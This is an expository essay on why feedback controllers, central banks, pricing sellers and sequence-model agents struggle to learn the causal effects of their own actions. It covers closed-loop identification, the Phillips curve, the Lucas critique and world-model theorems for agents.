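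This works only if the control is imperfect, and it needs far more data when the control is good. The uncertainty in the estimated effect of heating after n days is about sd(e₂)/(sd(e₁)√n), by the standard formula. If both errors are typically one degree, 100 days reduce it to 0.1. If the householder is typically wrong by a tenth of a degree instead, reaching the same precision takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

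The householder's mistakes must also be random. Someone who always makes 90% of the necessary correction controls the temperature badly, but the heating still depends exactly on the weather, so no regression can separate their effects. The house is coolest on the days with the most heating. Rowe was right that the problem isn't solved by watching a similar driver, who presses the accelerator on hills but never quite enough.

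A more serious difficulty is that the regression estimates the heating's effect correctly only if the heating doesn't respond to anything the regression leaves out. Shalizi's householder meets this condition by never looking at the indoor thermometer. But a thermostat responds only to the indoor temperature, so it turns up the boiler when someone opens a window, which is part of e₂. If the heating cancels e₂ completely, the regression estimates the heating's effect as Var(e₁)/[Var(e₁) + Var(e₂)]. With typical errors of 0.1 degrees for e₁ and 1 degree for e₂, the estimate is about 0.01, while the true effect is 1.

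One of Kennaway's simulations shows how little unmeasured disturbance this takes. He split the disturbance into a part an observer could measure, with 90% of the variance, and a part the observer could not. The controlled variable is the sum of the action and the whole disturbance, but its correlation with the sum of the action and the measured part was only 0.13. His reported figures imply that a regression on the action and the measured disturbance would estimate the effect of each at about 0.02, when the true value is 1.

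To learn how a feedback controller's actions affect the system, an observer has to measure almost every disturbance or find changes in the action that the feedback did not cause. Economists face the same choice when they study central banks.

### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the relation between inflation and economic slack, or unused capacity such as unemployed workers. When there is little slack, costs and prices tend to rise faster. Central banks rely on this relation when they raise interest rates to slow the economy and reduce inflation. In recent decades the relation has been hard to see in American data, and some economists have concluded that it has weakened or disappeared. McLeay and Tenreyro show that good monetary policy would make the relation hard to see even if it had not changed.

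Let π be the difference between inflation and its target, and let x be the output gap, which is how far output is above its normal level. Let u be a cost shock, such as a jump in the price of oil. Leaving aside expected future inflation, which the full model includes, the Phillips curve is

π = κx + u, with κ > 0

The central bank can choose x by changing interest rates. It wants both inflation and output to be near their normal levels, so it minimises π² + λx², where λ is the weight it puts on output. Substituting for π and setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives 2κ(κx + u) + 2λx = 0. Since κx + u is π, this means that

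π = −(λ/κ)x

Every observation lies on this line, which slopes downwards even though the Phillips curve slopes upwards. Changes in demand would move the economy along the Phillips curve, but the bank offsets them, so they affect neither inflation nor output. After a cost shock, the bank accepts some extra inflation and some lost output, so inflation and output move in opposite directions.

McLeay and Tenreyro simulated 1,000 periods of the full model with a true slope of 0.1275, and a simple regression gave −0.167. They then added random errors in policy, which have the same role as the householder's mistakes in Shalizi's example:

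| Variance of cost shocks relative to policy errors | Estimated slope | Estimated slope, allowing for expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as large | −0.167 | −0.181 |
| Equal | −0.087 | −0.079 |
| One hundredth as large | 0.252 | 0.1275 |

An economist could recover the true slope only when most of the variation came from the central bank's errors. This may be one reason the curve was easier to find in the past. A. W. Phillips based the original curve on British data from 1861 to 1913, when Britain was on the gold standard, and McLeay and Tenreyro note that the problem they describe would not have arisen then.

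Good policy also makes inflation harder to forecast. If the bank offsets every change in demand and the cost shocks are unpredictable, the best forecast is the target, and knowing κ doesn't improve it. McLeay and Tenreyro cite the economists Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak, who argued for this reason that central banks' models should not be judged by how well they forecast inflation during a period of successful stabilisation. A poor forecasting record is then only weak evidence against a model. It doesn't support the model either, since a bank with a wrong model could make the same defence.

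### Evidence from American cities

The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it cannot offset a boom in a single city. McLeay and Tenreyro used this fact to look for the hidden Phillips curve. They measured slack by unemployment, which is high when output is low, so the curve should have a negative slope if the relationship holds.

In national data from 1990 to 2018, the simplest regression gave a slope of −0.20, and some other versions gave slopes close to zero. Pooling all the observations from 28 metropolitan areas between 1990 and 2017 gave a slope of only −0.15. Allowing for differences between years, which removes national shocks and the Federal Reserve's response to them, made it −0.27. Also allowing for lasting differences between cities made it −0.38. By this estimate, one extra percentage point of unemployment in a city lowers its inflation by almost 0.4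 points in the short run.

This is good evidence that slack still affects prices. It is less clear that policy explains why the national relation weakened, because a comparison between cities over one period does not show whether the slope used to be steeper.

### Has the curve itself become flatter?

Del Negro, Lenza and colleagues (2020) argue in *What's Up with the Phillips Curve?* that the Phillips curve has flattened. If the Federal Reserve had kept inflation stable by offsetting changes in demand, those changes should have had little effect on output and employment. But unemployment rose from below 5% in 2006–2007 to 10% at the end of 2009, then fell below 4% by 2018–2019, while core inflation was almost always between 1% and 2.5%.

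Del Negro and colleagues tested this more directly by examining the effects of financial shocks, which they identified from changes in the extra return that lenders demand on company bonds. These shocks, which reduce demand, lowered economic activity both before and after 1990. Inflation also fell significantly before 1990, but it has hardly reacted since. They then fitted a detailed model of the economy to both periods. The model broadly reproduced the difference between the periods when they let only the slope of the Phillips curve change, but not when they let only policy change. They concluded that the slope had fallen a long way, though not to zero, and that better policy probably played a smaller part.

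Bergholt, Furlanetto and Vaccaro-Grange (2024), in *Did Monetary Policy Kill the Phillips Curve?*, analysed American data and reached the opposite conclusion. They used a statistical model to separate the effects of demand shocks from those of all supply shocks, not only cost shocks. Demand shocks move the economy along the Phillips curve, and the slope that these shocks traced out was roughly stable. Supply shocks trace out the line that reflects the central bank's response, and this line has become much flatter since the mid-1990s, as expected if the bank controlled inflation more strictly. Supply shocks also came to explain a larger share of the changes in output, whereas a flatter Phillips curve should have reduced that share.

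Evidence from US states has not settled the matter. Jonathon Hazell and colleagues converted state-level estimates into a national slope and found it to be flat. Del Negro and colleagues cite this result, which suggests that a steep slope across cities may not hold for the whole country. But Hazell and colleagues also found that the slope had declined only modestly since the 1980s, as Bergholt and colleagues emphasise, and a curve that was already fairly flat cannot explain much of the change.

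The two sides disagree mainly because nobody observes demand shocks directly and each side identifies them differently. The continued swings in unemployment are hard to explain by policy alone, so Del Negro and colleagues have a strong case against the view that the Federal Reserve cancelled all changes in demand. Policy may still have played a substantial role, since a central bank can offset part of a shock.

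McLeay and Tenreyro warn that a central bank that mistakes a hidden Phillips curve for a flat one will overestimate how much output it must give up to reduce inflation. It may then tolerate too much inflation, and at worst it may decide that slack and inflation are unrelated and stop trying to balance them.

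## Wrong models that predict well while the policy stays fixed

A central bank may conclude that inflation is unrelated to economic slack because its own policy shaped the data it learned from. Better records would not necessarily correct this mistake. An agent can record every measurement and action perfectly, forecast as well as anyone could, and still be wrong about whether its actions raise or lower the variable it controls. The mistake doesn't show in its forecasts until the policy changes.

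### The standard example

Closed-loop identification means estimating how a system works while a controller is running it. Engineers often have to do this, usually because the system may be unstable without control, or because switching the controller off may be unsafe or stop production (Ritschel, 2024, *Stochastic Adaptive Control*).

The textbook case has one measurement and one action. Let y(t) be how far a house is above its target temperature in hour t, and u(t) the heating above or below its usual level. Then

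y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t+1)

where a is the share of a deviation that would remain an hour later if the heating did not respond, b is the effect of one extra unit of heating, and e is a random disturbance. The agent's policy is u(t) = −k·y(t), where k is called the gain. Substituting the policy into the first equation gives

y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + e(t+1)

so the temperatures depend on a and b only through a − bk. Suppose that a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and k = 1. Then 40% of each deviation remains an hour later. A model with a = 0.1 and b = −0.3 also gives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. It makes the same forecast as the true model in every hour and gets the same score on every measure of accuracy, although according to this model heating cools the house. Ritschel gives the general rule, which in this notation is that adding any number γ to b and kγ to a leaves the forecasts unchanged. Here γ is −0.8.

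The models disagree as soon as the gain changes:

| Gain k | True share remaining, 0.9 − 0.5k | Wrong model's forecast, 0.1 + 0.3k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0 (no control) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| −1/3 | 1.07 | 0 |

If the disturbance has a variance of 1, both models have a mean squared error of 1 at the old gain. At the best gain, 1.8, the wrong model's error rises to 1.41. But an agent that trusted the wrong model would choose a gain of −1/3 and turn the heating up whenever the house was too warm. Deviations would then grow by 7% an hour, although the agent would expect them to vanish within the hour.

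More hours of data under the old policy would not help. The heating varies all the time, but it is always the same multiple of the temperature, and Ritschel warns that a varied input is not enough if the controller is too simple. This is the same ambiguity as in the causal hierarchy theorem, and it arises here even though only two numbers in the system's equation are unknown.

A slightly more complex policy removes the ambiguity. Suppose the heating also responds to the temperature an hour earlier, so that u(t) = −y(t) − 0.2·y(t−1). The true system then gives y(t+1) = 0.4·y(t) − 0.1·y(t−1) plus the disturbance, while the wrong model has +0.06 in place of −0.1. The older temperature can affect the next one only through the heating, so its coefficient determines b. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, prove more generally that if the controller is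 complex enough relative to the model, ordinary disturbances are enough to single out one model. But if the walls store heat, the older temperature also affects the next one directly. The agent then needs a more complex model, for which this policy is too simple, and the ambiguity returns.

### The best action without the right model

An agent with the wrong a and b can still reach the best possible policy. In the early 1970s, Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark developed the self-tuning regulator, a controller that adjusts its own gain as it runs. Åström explains it in *Self-Tuning Regulators* (1975) using a system like the heated house.

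The regulator repeats two steps. It fits a number α in the model y(t+1) = α·y(t) + u(t) + error, which assumes that b is 1. It then sets the gain to α, which would be the best gain if the model were true.

Suppose the controller starts with a gain of 1 and refits the model using only fresh data each time. The next temperature is on average 0.4·y(t). In the model, heating contributes −y(t) to this, so the best fit is α = 1.4. With a gain of 1.4, the next temperature is on average 0.2·y(t), and the fit becomes 1.6. The estimate then moves to 1.7, 1.75 and so on, halving its distance to 1.8 each time. Åström's version uses all the past data, so it moves more slowly. At 1.8, no part of a deviation remains an hour later, so successive temperatures are uncorrelated and the estimate stops changing.

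The final model has a = 1.8 and b = 1, both twice their true values. But the regulator has learned the correct ratio a/b, which alone determines the gain that minimises the variance of the temperature. If a share c of each disturbance carries over into the next hour, the best gain is (a + c)/b. Åström shows that if the regulator converges, it finds this gain too, without learning a, b or c. In his simulation, the estimate of a stayed biased, but after 50 steps the gain performed almost as well as the best one.

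The regulator's designer does need to know one causal fact, the sign of b. If heating cooled the house, with b = −0.5, the same two steps would multiply the distance from the right gain by 1.5 each time. A stability proof that Åström reports assumes more knowledge, including the delay before an action takes effect.

With that much supplied, self-tuning regulators worked on real equipment. By 1975 engineers had used them on a paper machine and an ore crusher, and one of the regulators had steered a supertanker for more than a year. The simplest version took at most 30 lines of Fortran.

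Whether this kind of learning succeeds depends on the goal. *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems* (Van Schuppen, 1994) distinguishes three combinations of system and controller. The ideal system is the true system with the controller designed for it. The real system is the true system with the controller designed for the estimated model. The imaginary system is the estimated model with that same controller. Learning stops when the real and imaginary systems produce the same outputs, because the model then predicts everything the engineer sees. But the engineer wants the real system to perform as well as the ideal one.

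Van Schuppen proved that learning succeeds if the goal is to minimise the variance of the output or to make deviations die away at a chosen rate. It can fail in linear quadratic control, which weighs deviations against the effort of correcting them. He conjectured that learning succeeds exactly when the outputs alone determine how well the controller is meeting its goal.

Suppose the householder in the heated house example wants to minimise the average of y² + u², because changing the heating is costly too. With the true model, the standard formula gives a gain of 0.62 and an average cost of 2.12. A householder who has estimated a = 0.798 and b = 0.161 will calculate a gain of 0.3. This model predicts that 75% of each deviation will remain, which is correct because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.3 is also 0.75. The average cost is 2.49, about 17% more than necessary, but the householder can't discover the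 error from the temperature readings.

### When every observation confirms a poor action

Economists call this outcome incomplete learning and have studied it mostly in sellers who don't know the demand for their product. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Michael Rothschild, which it says showed that the seller's problem often resembles a slot machine with two arms. A gambler who has bad luck with the better arm may switch to the other one for good and never discover the mistake. This can happen even to a seller who plans ahead perfectly, because another trial may cost more than the information seems to be worth.

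Suppose a seller knows from long experience that a price of 8 sells 20 units a day, but not how sales respond to other prices. Daily sales at price p are 20 − β(p − 8) on average, and production costs nothing. The true β is 10, so the best price is 5, which would sell 50 units and bring in 250. The seller estimates β at 2.5 and therefore charges 8, which brings in 160. Every value of β predicts average sales of 20 at that price, so each day's sales agree with the estimate, and the seller keeps earning 90 a day less than it could.

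*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) calls a price at which all the possible demand curves cross an "uninformative price". A seller could choose such a price by accident, but the way it learns can also lead it there. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) studied a decision maker who updates an estimate after every observation and then acts as if it were exactly right, an approach called certainty equivalence. They proved that the estimates have a positive probability of converging to an uninformative point where they are wrong. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) found signs of the same convergence in a numerical study of a company that pays electricity customers to use less power.

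The seller and the self-tuning regulator both have wrong models that fit everything they observe, and no one could tell from their forecasts alone which of them was doing well. When the regulator's gain is wrong, each temperature deviation helps predict the next, and its fitting rule keeps changing the gain until that pattern is gone. The seller's poor price of 8 produces no such pattern in the sales figures, which would look the same if 8 were the best price.

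### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the large statistical models governments then used could not predict the effects of new policies. The models' equations described how people had behaved under the old policies, and people would change their behaviour once they understood the new ones.

The usual example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. A central bank has kept inflation near 2% for years, so people expect 2%. The records then fit the equation

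unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

very well, and an economist who relies on it will advise that permanent inflation of 6% would cut unemployment to 3%. It would do so only until people came to expect 6%. Unemployment would then go back to 5%, with inflation three times as high. The 6 in the equation was never a fact about the economy alone. It was the economy's 5 plus half of the 2% that the old policy had taught people to expect, much as the 0.4 in the heated house combined the house with the thermostat. One difference is that the house's a and b never change, whereas here the policy changes what people do.

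Trygve Haavelmo described the problem before Lucas did. In 1944 he wrote about someone who measures how a car's top speed on a flat road depends on the pressure on the throttle. The relation may be accurate enough to drive by, but it doesn't explain how the car works and may fail when any part of the car changes. Lucas's remedy was to model the things that a new policy should not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This helps only if the economist gets those right, and the old data may not be enough to identify them.

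The evidence on how much the critique matters in practice is mixed. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the papers that cited Lucas and found hardly any that demonstrated the effect in real data. However, in 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction, and the usual test often failed to detect it in samples of realistic length. The shortage of examples is therefore weaker evidence against the critique than it seems. Glenn Rudebusch argued in 2005 that American monetary policy had not changed enough to detectably alter the standard statistical relations. The apparent flattening of the Phillips curve may be an exception, if Bergholt and colleagues are right that stricter policy caused it.

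Rudebusch's explanation is plausible, and the heated house behaves the same way. If the gain rises from 1 to 1.1, the true share remaining is 0.35 and the wrong model predicts 0.43, a difference that adds less than 1% to its squared error. A model fitted under one policy can therefore predict adequately after small policy changes but very badly after large ones, so a good record with small changes is little reason to trust it with a large one.

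### Sequence models and their own actions

A policy also changes when one agent takes over from another. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this for sequence models, which are AI systems, such as language models, that learn to predict what comes next in a series. Developers can turn such a model into an agent by training it on records of an expert at work and then carrying out the actions it predicts.

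Ortega and colleagues' simplest case has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on the results, without access to what the expert knew, learns that whoever opens a box gets a prize. This predicts the expert's results perfectly. When the model acts, it has to pick a box at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty. It uses P(prize | box 1 opened), which is 1, when it should use P(prize | do(open box 1)), which is 0.5. They call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is.

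The error can grow over time. In another of their examples, an expert plays a slot machine with five arms, choosing the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the model tries arm 3 and wins nothing. This failure should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other single arm, by three. But a model that treats its choice as if the expert had made it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1, or six. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in an arm that has just failed. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, this kind of model settled mainly on a wrong arm. When it instead treated its actions as interventions, and so learned only from their results, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs.

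That correction requires knowing what the expert could see that the model could not. Ortega and colleagues showed that a model can learn the correction if an expert is available during training to say what they would have done in each situation the model gets into. They left open how a model could learn it from recordings alone. They also noted that the problem is small when the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

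Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes these delusions without an expert. For example, a stock-trading model that has seen only experts profiting from every trade will expect to profit too, until it is retrained on the results of its own random trades.

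They identified a second fault, in how the model accounts for its own future actions. In a game of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of later choices, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners start with a diamond, so a model that imitates winners starts with a diamond a third of the time. After a first diamond, the model would always choose diamonds and win, but it makes its first choice as if someone less competent were going to finish the game. Under their retraining rule, the share of games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. A larger model trained on more of the same games would still choose a diamond first only 1/3 of the time. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence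 in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, extended the proof that retraining reduces this fault.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in language models. They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made at the hundredth turn, and larger models did no better. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected. Developers usually train those models partly on the models' own attempts, which fits the result of Douglas and colleagues, but working out each answer afresh could also explain the improvement. Ortega and colleagues' warning therefore applies more to models that have only learned to predict other people's text than to the systems that followed.

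### Varying the action on purpose

The most direct remedy is for the agent to add some random variation to its actions. In the heated house the policy becomes

u(t) = −k·y(t) + r(t)

where a coin toss each hour decides whether r is +0.5 or −0.5. The temperature then follows

y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + b·r(t) + e(t+1)

The coin is independent of the temperature and the disturbances, so the average temperature after heads minus the average after tails is b × 0.5 − b × (−0.5) = b. This difference is 0.5 in the true system, but the wrong model predicts −0.3. Once the agent knows b, it can work out a from a − b = 0.4.

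By the standard formula, 400 hours of this variation would give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.1, which is easily small enough to rule out −0.3. The temperature would be less steady during that time, with a variance of 1.26 instead of 1.19, which adds about 30 to the total squared deviation. The agent can then raise the gain to 1.8, which lowers the variance to 1 and makes up for the added deviation in about 160 hours. A gentler variation of ±0.1 would need 10,000 hours to reach the same precision and would add the same 30 in total, so it would mainly delay the benefit.

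Varying the target enough can have the same effect as tossing a coin. *Self-Tuning Trackers* (Kumar and Praly, 1987) defines a target as "sufficiently rich" of order n, where n is the largest number for which no fixed weighted sum of n successive values is always zero. A constant target has order 1, because the difference between successive values is always zero, and each sine wave added to it raises the order by 2. The paper's controller keeps the average squared error as low as possible whatever the target, but it is certain to find the true parameters only if the target's order is high enough for the number of unknowns. A thermostat set to 20°C all winter may therefore control the temperature as well as possible while learning very little about the house.

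Sometimes nobody can add a test signal. Anderson and Gevers (1982), in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, considered plants run by a human operator whose rule is unknown. Under certain conditions, engineers can identify such a plant from irregularities in the operator's actions, if some of them are independent of the disturbances. Engineers can also identify a plant by changing the gain. In the heated house, the shares remaining at gains of 1 and 1.8 give two equations, a − b = 0.4 and a − 1.8b = 0, whose only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.5.

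Deciding how much to experiment is harder than showing that experiments work. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum coined the term dual control for the problem of choosing actions that both steer a system and reveal how it works. The seller estimates that a price of 7 would sell 22.5 units and bring in 157.5, so a trial seems to cost 2.5 a day. In fact it would sell 30 units and bring in 210. The seller might accept the apparent loss to gain information, but not if they look only at today's revenue.

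An optimal dual controller would have to consider how every possible action would change its later estimates, and how those estimates would change its later actions. Åström wrote in 1975 that this required "exorbitant calculations" and that the approach had given insight but no working regulators. His self-tuning regulators were deliberately "nondual", meaning that they learn from whatever happens but never act in order to learn.

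*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* relies on a result by Josef Broder and Paat Rusmevichientong that a seller must move away from the uninformative price to learn anything, and loses revenue both by doing so and by staying ignorant. In the worst case, the total loss over T periods grows at least in proportion to √T under any pricing policy. Keskin and Zeevi found that forced experiments are not always necessary, because a decision maker can get more accurate results by limiting how much past data the estimates use. This is probably because estimates based on less data fluctuate more, which keeps the actions varied.

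An agent with a list of candidate models can save effort by trying only the actions on which they disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* tested this on neural networks that read three-digit numbers in images where the ink colour varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed 26% of the time from those based on the digit's shape. About 14 edits per image were enough to establish which features a network was using, provided the right explanation was on the list. When it wasn't, some conclusions were wrong without any sign of it. Trying 20 random edits exposed 69% of these wrong conclusions.

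## Whether skill at control is evidence of understanding

Controlling a system well doesn't always require an accurate model of it. The self-tuning regulator controlled a house as well as possible with a model whose two numbers were both wrong. Still, someone who keeps a system where they want it seems to know how it works, perhaps better than someone who only forecasts it, and researchers have tried since 1970 to prove that good control requires a model. Whether it does depends on how many different things the controller can do.

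### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, considered a regulator that responds to a system's state to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. In the heated house, the state is the weather, the action is the boiler setting and the outcome is the indoor temperature. Suppose that without heating the house would be at 14°C, 8°C or 3°C, depending on the weather. A regulator that adds 6, 12 or 17 degrees respectively keeps the house at 20°C, so the entropy is zero.

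Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. Its behaviour is therefore a mapping from states to actions, and they called a regulator that has one a model of the system. They concluded that good regulation requires making a model, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment to keep its owner alive.

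Conant and Ashby's proof covers fewer regulators than the title of their paper implies. Suppose a house has a gas boiler and an electric heater, each able to add 12 degrees. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them controls the temperature perfectly, but the weather doesn't determine which one it uses. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore applies to only some good regulators.

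A more serious problem is that the mapping can contain very little. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that it can assign the same action to every state. If a house were so well insulated that it stayed at 20°C in any weather, the simplest good regulator would always do nothing, and that rule would count as a model. Even a mapping with many different actions only lists the right action for each state. Someone who had the list would know which boiler setting suits a cold day, but not how warm the house would be at any other setting. That is a question about an untried intervention, so the list does not amount to causal understanding.

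Entropy is also an odd measure of success, because it doesn't measure how close the result is to the target. A regulator that held the house at 5°C all winter would score as well as one that held it at 20°C.

### What a thermostat has to contain

Modern control theory has a more precise result, the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes as the rigorous statement that plays a similar role. Under this principle, if a controller for a linear system completely removes the effect of a whole class of disturbances, and continues to do so when the system changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

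Kennaway's thermostat, whose heating O follows dO/dt = k(R − P), gives an example of such a copy. In constant weather, the heating changes until the error R − P is zero and then stays constant. The constant disturbance D obeys dD/dt = 0, and with no error the thermostat's equation becomes dO/dt = 0, so the thermostat contains a copy of that very simple process.

A thermostat that changes the heating at a rate of k(R − P), where R is the set temperature and P is the measured one, has no internal model of a steadily changing disturbance. If a falling outdoor temperature would cool the house by c degrees an hour, the heating has to rise at the same rate to compensate, which happens only if R − P = c/k. With c = 1 and k = 10, the house stays a tenth of a degree too cool while the outdoor temperature keeps falling. To remove this error, a controller would have to track the disturbance's rate of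 change as well as its level.

The thermostat's internal model is therefore a crude model of the weather's pattern and includes nothing about the walls or the boiler's power. Ruffini adds that the principle has no complete equivalent for nonlinear systems.

Ruffini's version is not restricted to linear systems. It measures the complexity of a record by the length of the shortest program that would print it. If a regulator shortens the temperature record by Δ bits, the probability of any explanation in which the regulator and the world share fewer than Δ bits of information roughly halves for each missing bit. The thermostat is an awkward case for this theorem. Its description is short, so it cannot share much information with anything, yet over a year of irregular weather it could shorten the temperature record by far more bits than it could share. Ruffini's probabilities start from an assumption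 that favours short programs, but looking inside a thermostat provides better evidence than that assumption.

Virgo and colleagues take a different approach, in which an agent's model is partly an observer's interpretation. They start with a "good set" of acceptable states, such as room temperatures between 19°C and 25°C. An agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. They proved that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment. The attributed beliefs change consistently with what the agent senses, and they imply that its goal will always remain satisfied.

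A crude thermostat illustrates the theorem. Suppose a house warms by one degree an hour when the boiler is on and cools by one degree an hour when it is off, and the thermostat switches the boiler off at 21°C and on at 19°C.

| State of the thermostat | Temperatures the house can have | Next change of state |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler on | 19°C or 20°C | Switches off when the reading is 21°C |
| Boiler off | 20°C or 21°C | Switches on when the reading is 19°C |

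An observer can treat the middle column as the thermostat's beliefs. With the boiler on, it "believes" that the house is at 19°C or 20°C. If the next reading is 21°C, the boiler turns off and the belief becomes "20°C or 21°C", which is still true but less exact than the reading. The definition allows this because an agent may forget information it does not need.

The observer also has to supply the rule that the house gains or loses a degree an hour. If someone moves the thermostat to a larger house, whose temperature changes by only half a degree an hour, it still keeps the temperature between 19°C and 21°C. The observer can then credit the thermostat with a correct model of the new house, although nothing inside it has changed. If it did contain a model, an engineer could take it apart and work out which house it came from, but the thermostat's parts are the same in both houses.

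Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. Their extreme example is a doorstop, which holds a door open and has only one state, so its supposed beliefs never change. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. A thermostat with two states is much nearer to the doorstop. The theorem applies to every good regulator, so knowing that a system is a good regulator doesn't tell us whether it is more like the doorstop or the detective.

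### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

An agent that can pursue many different goals is harder to explain without assuming it has a model. The self-tuning regulator had only one goal, to remove deviations completely. It found the right gain, a/b = 1.8, even though its model had the wrong values for a and b (1.8 and 1 instead of 0.9 and 0.5).

Suppose the owner now wants 40% of each deviation to remain, perhaps to reduce wear on the boiler. The share remaining is a − bk, so the right gain is (a − 0.4)/b, which is 1. Without further learning, the regulator would calculate 1.4 from its model, and only 20% would remain. If a controller chose the right gain for both goals, an observer could work out the true model from its choices, because the equations a/b = 1.8 and (a − 0.4)/b = 1 have only one solution, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5.

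Richens and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind. Their world model is an estimate of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the system moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. They assume the following:

- The system has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The transition probabilities do not change over time.
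- There are at least two actions, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent's action depends only on its goal and on what has happened so far, with no randomness.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

A goal's subgoals come in a fixed order, and a goal may offer alternatives. For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer. The failure rate is δ, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

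In the recovery procedure, an investigator offers the agent choices between two goals and watches which one it pursues. Suppose switching on the boiler warms a cool house within the hour with probability 0.7, and the investigator wants to learn this number from the agent. The agent must try the action 20 times, letting the house cool between trials. It can aim for either at most r warm results or more than r, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen.

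If r is 13, the chance of more than 13 warm results is 0.61, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 13". If r is 14, the chance of more than 14 is only 0.42, so a perfect agent switches to "at most 14". The investigator divides 14 by 20 to get an estimate of 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong value of r. With a failure rate of 0.3, it could switch at 14 or 15, so the estimate would be 0.70 or 0.75.

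In general, writing P for the true probability, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7, this gives:

| Maximum number of subgoals, n | Error bound if δ = 0.1 | Error bound if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The last column shows that even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must carry quite accurate information about the system, if it does so on long enough goals. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, then with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 the error can be almost 0.005, or nearly five times the probability itself. A very capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about a breakdown that happens once in a thousand hours.

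Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random artificial system with 20 states and five actions. The more experience an agent had, the longer the goals it could handle and the more accurate the model they recovered from it. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption in the list. In practice, the procedure depended on a low average failure rate.

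They also proved that nothing similar holds for agents that plan only one step ahead. Such an agent can perform perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to produce its target state. It need not know whether that action works 20% of the time or 99%, and nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices. A thermostat that switches the boiler on whenever the house is cold has this kind of skill.

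### How far the result extends

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that an agent cannot avoid revealing a model by choosing at random if its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, whatever the system is like, so its choices give no information about the system. An agent with a failure rate below one half has to favour the better alternative whenever it is much better than the other. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser than for agents that do not randomise.

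Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the agent can choose between getting a warm house in one trial, which has probability p, and failing to get one in several trials in a row. If it prefers three failures in a row to one success, then (1 − p)³ is at least p, so p is at most 0.32. If it also prefers one success to four failures in a row, p is at least 0.28. With goals like these, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

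The theorem holds even when the agent cannot see the system's state properly. Taken literally, this means that an agent to which all states look identical must still know how the system works, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The result depends on how the goals are defined. They have no deadline, so an agent that acts at random will eventually complete the required trials, and it needs knowledge only for its first choice. It may also achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it would not need to know the hidden states. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence that agents with poor sensors have a world model than it may seem.

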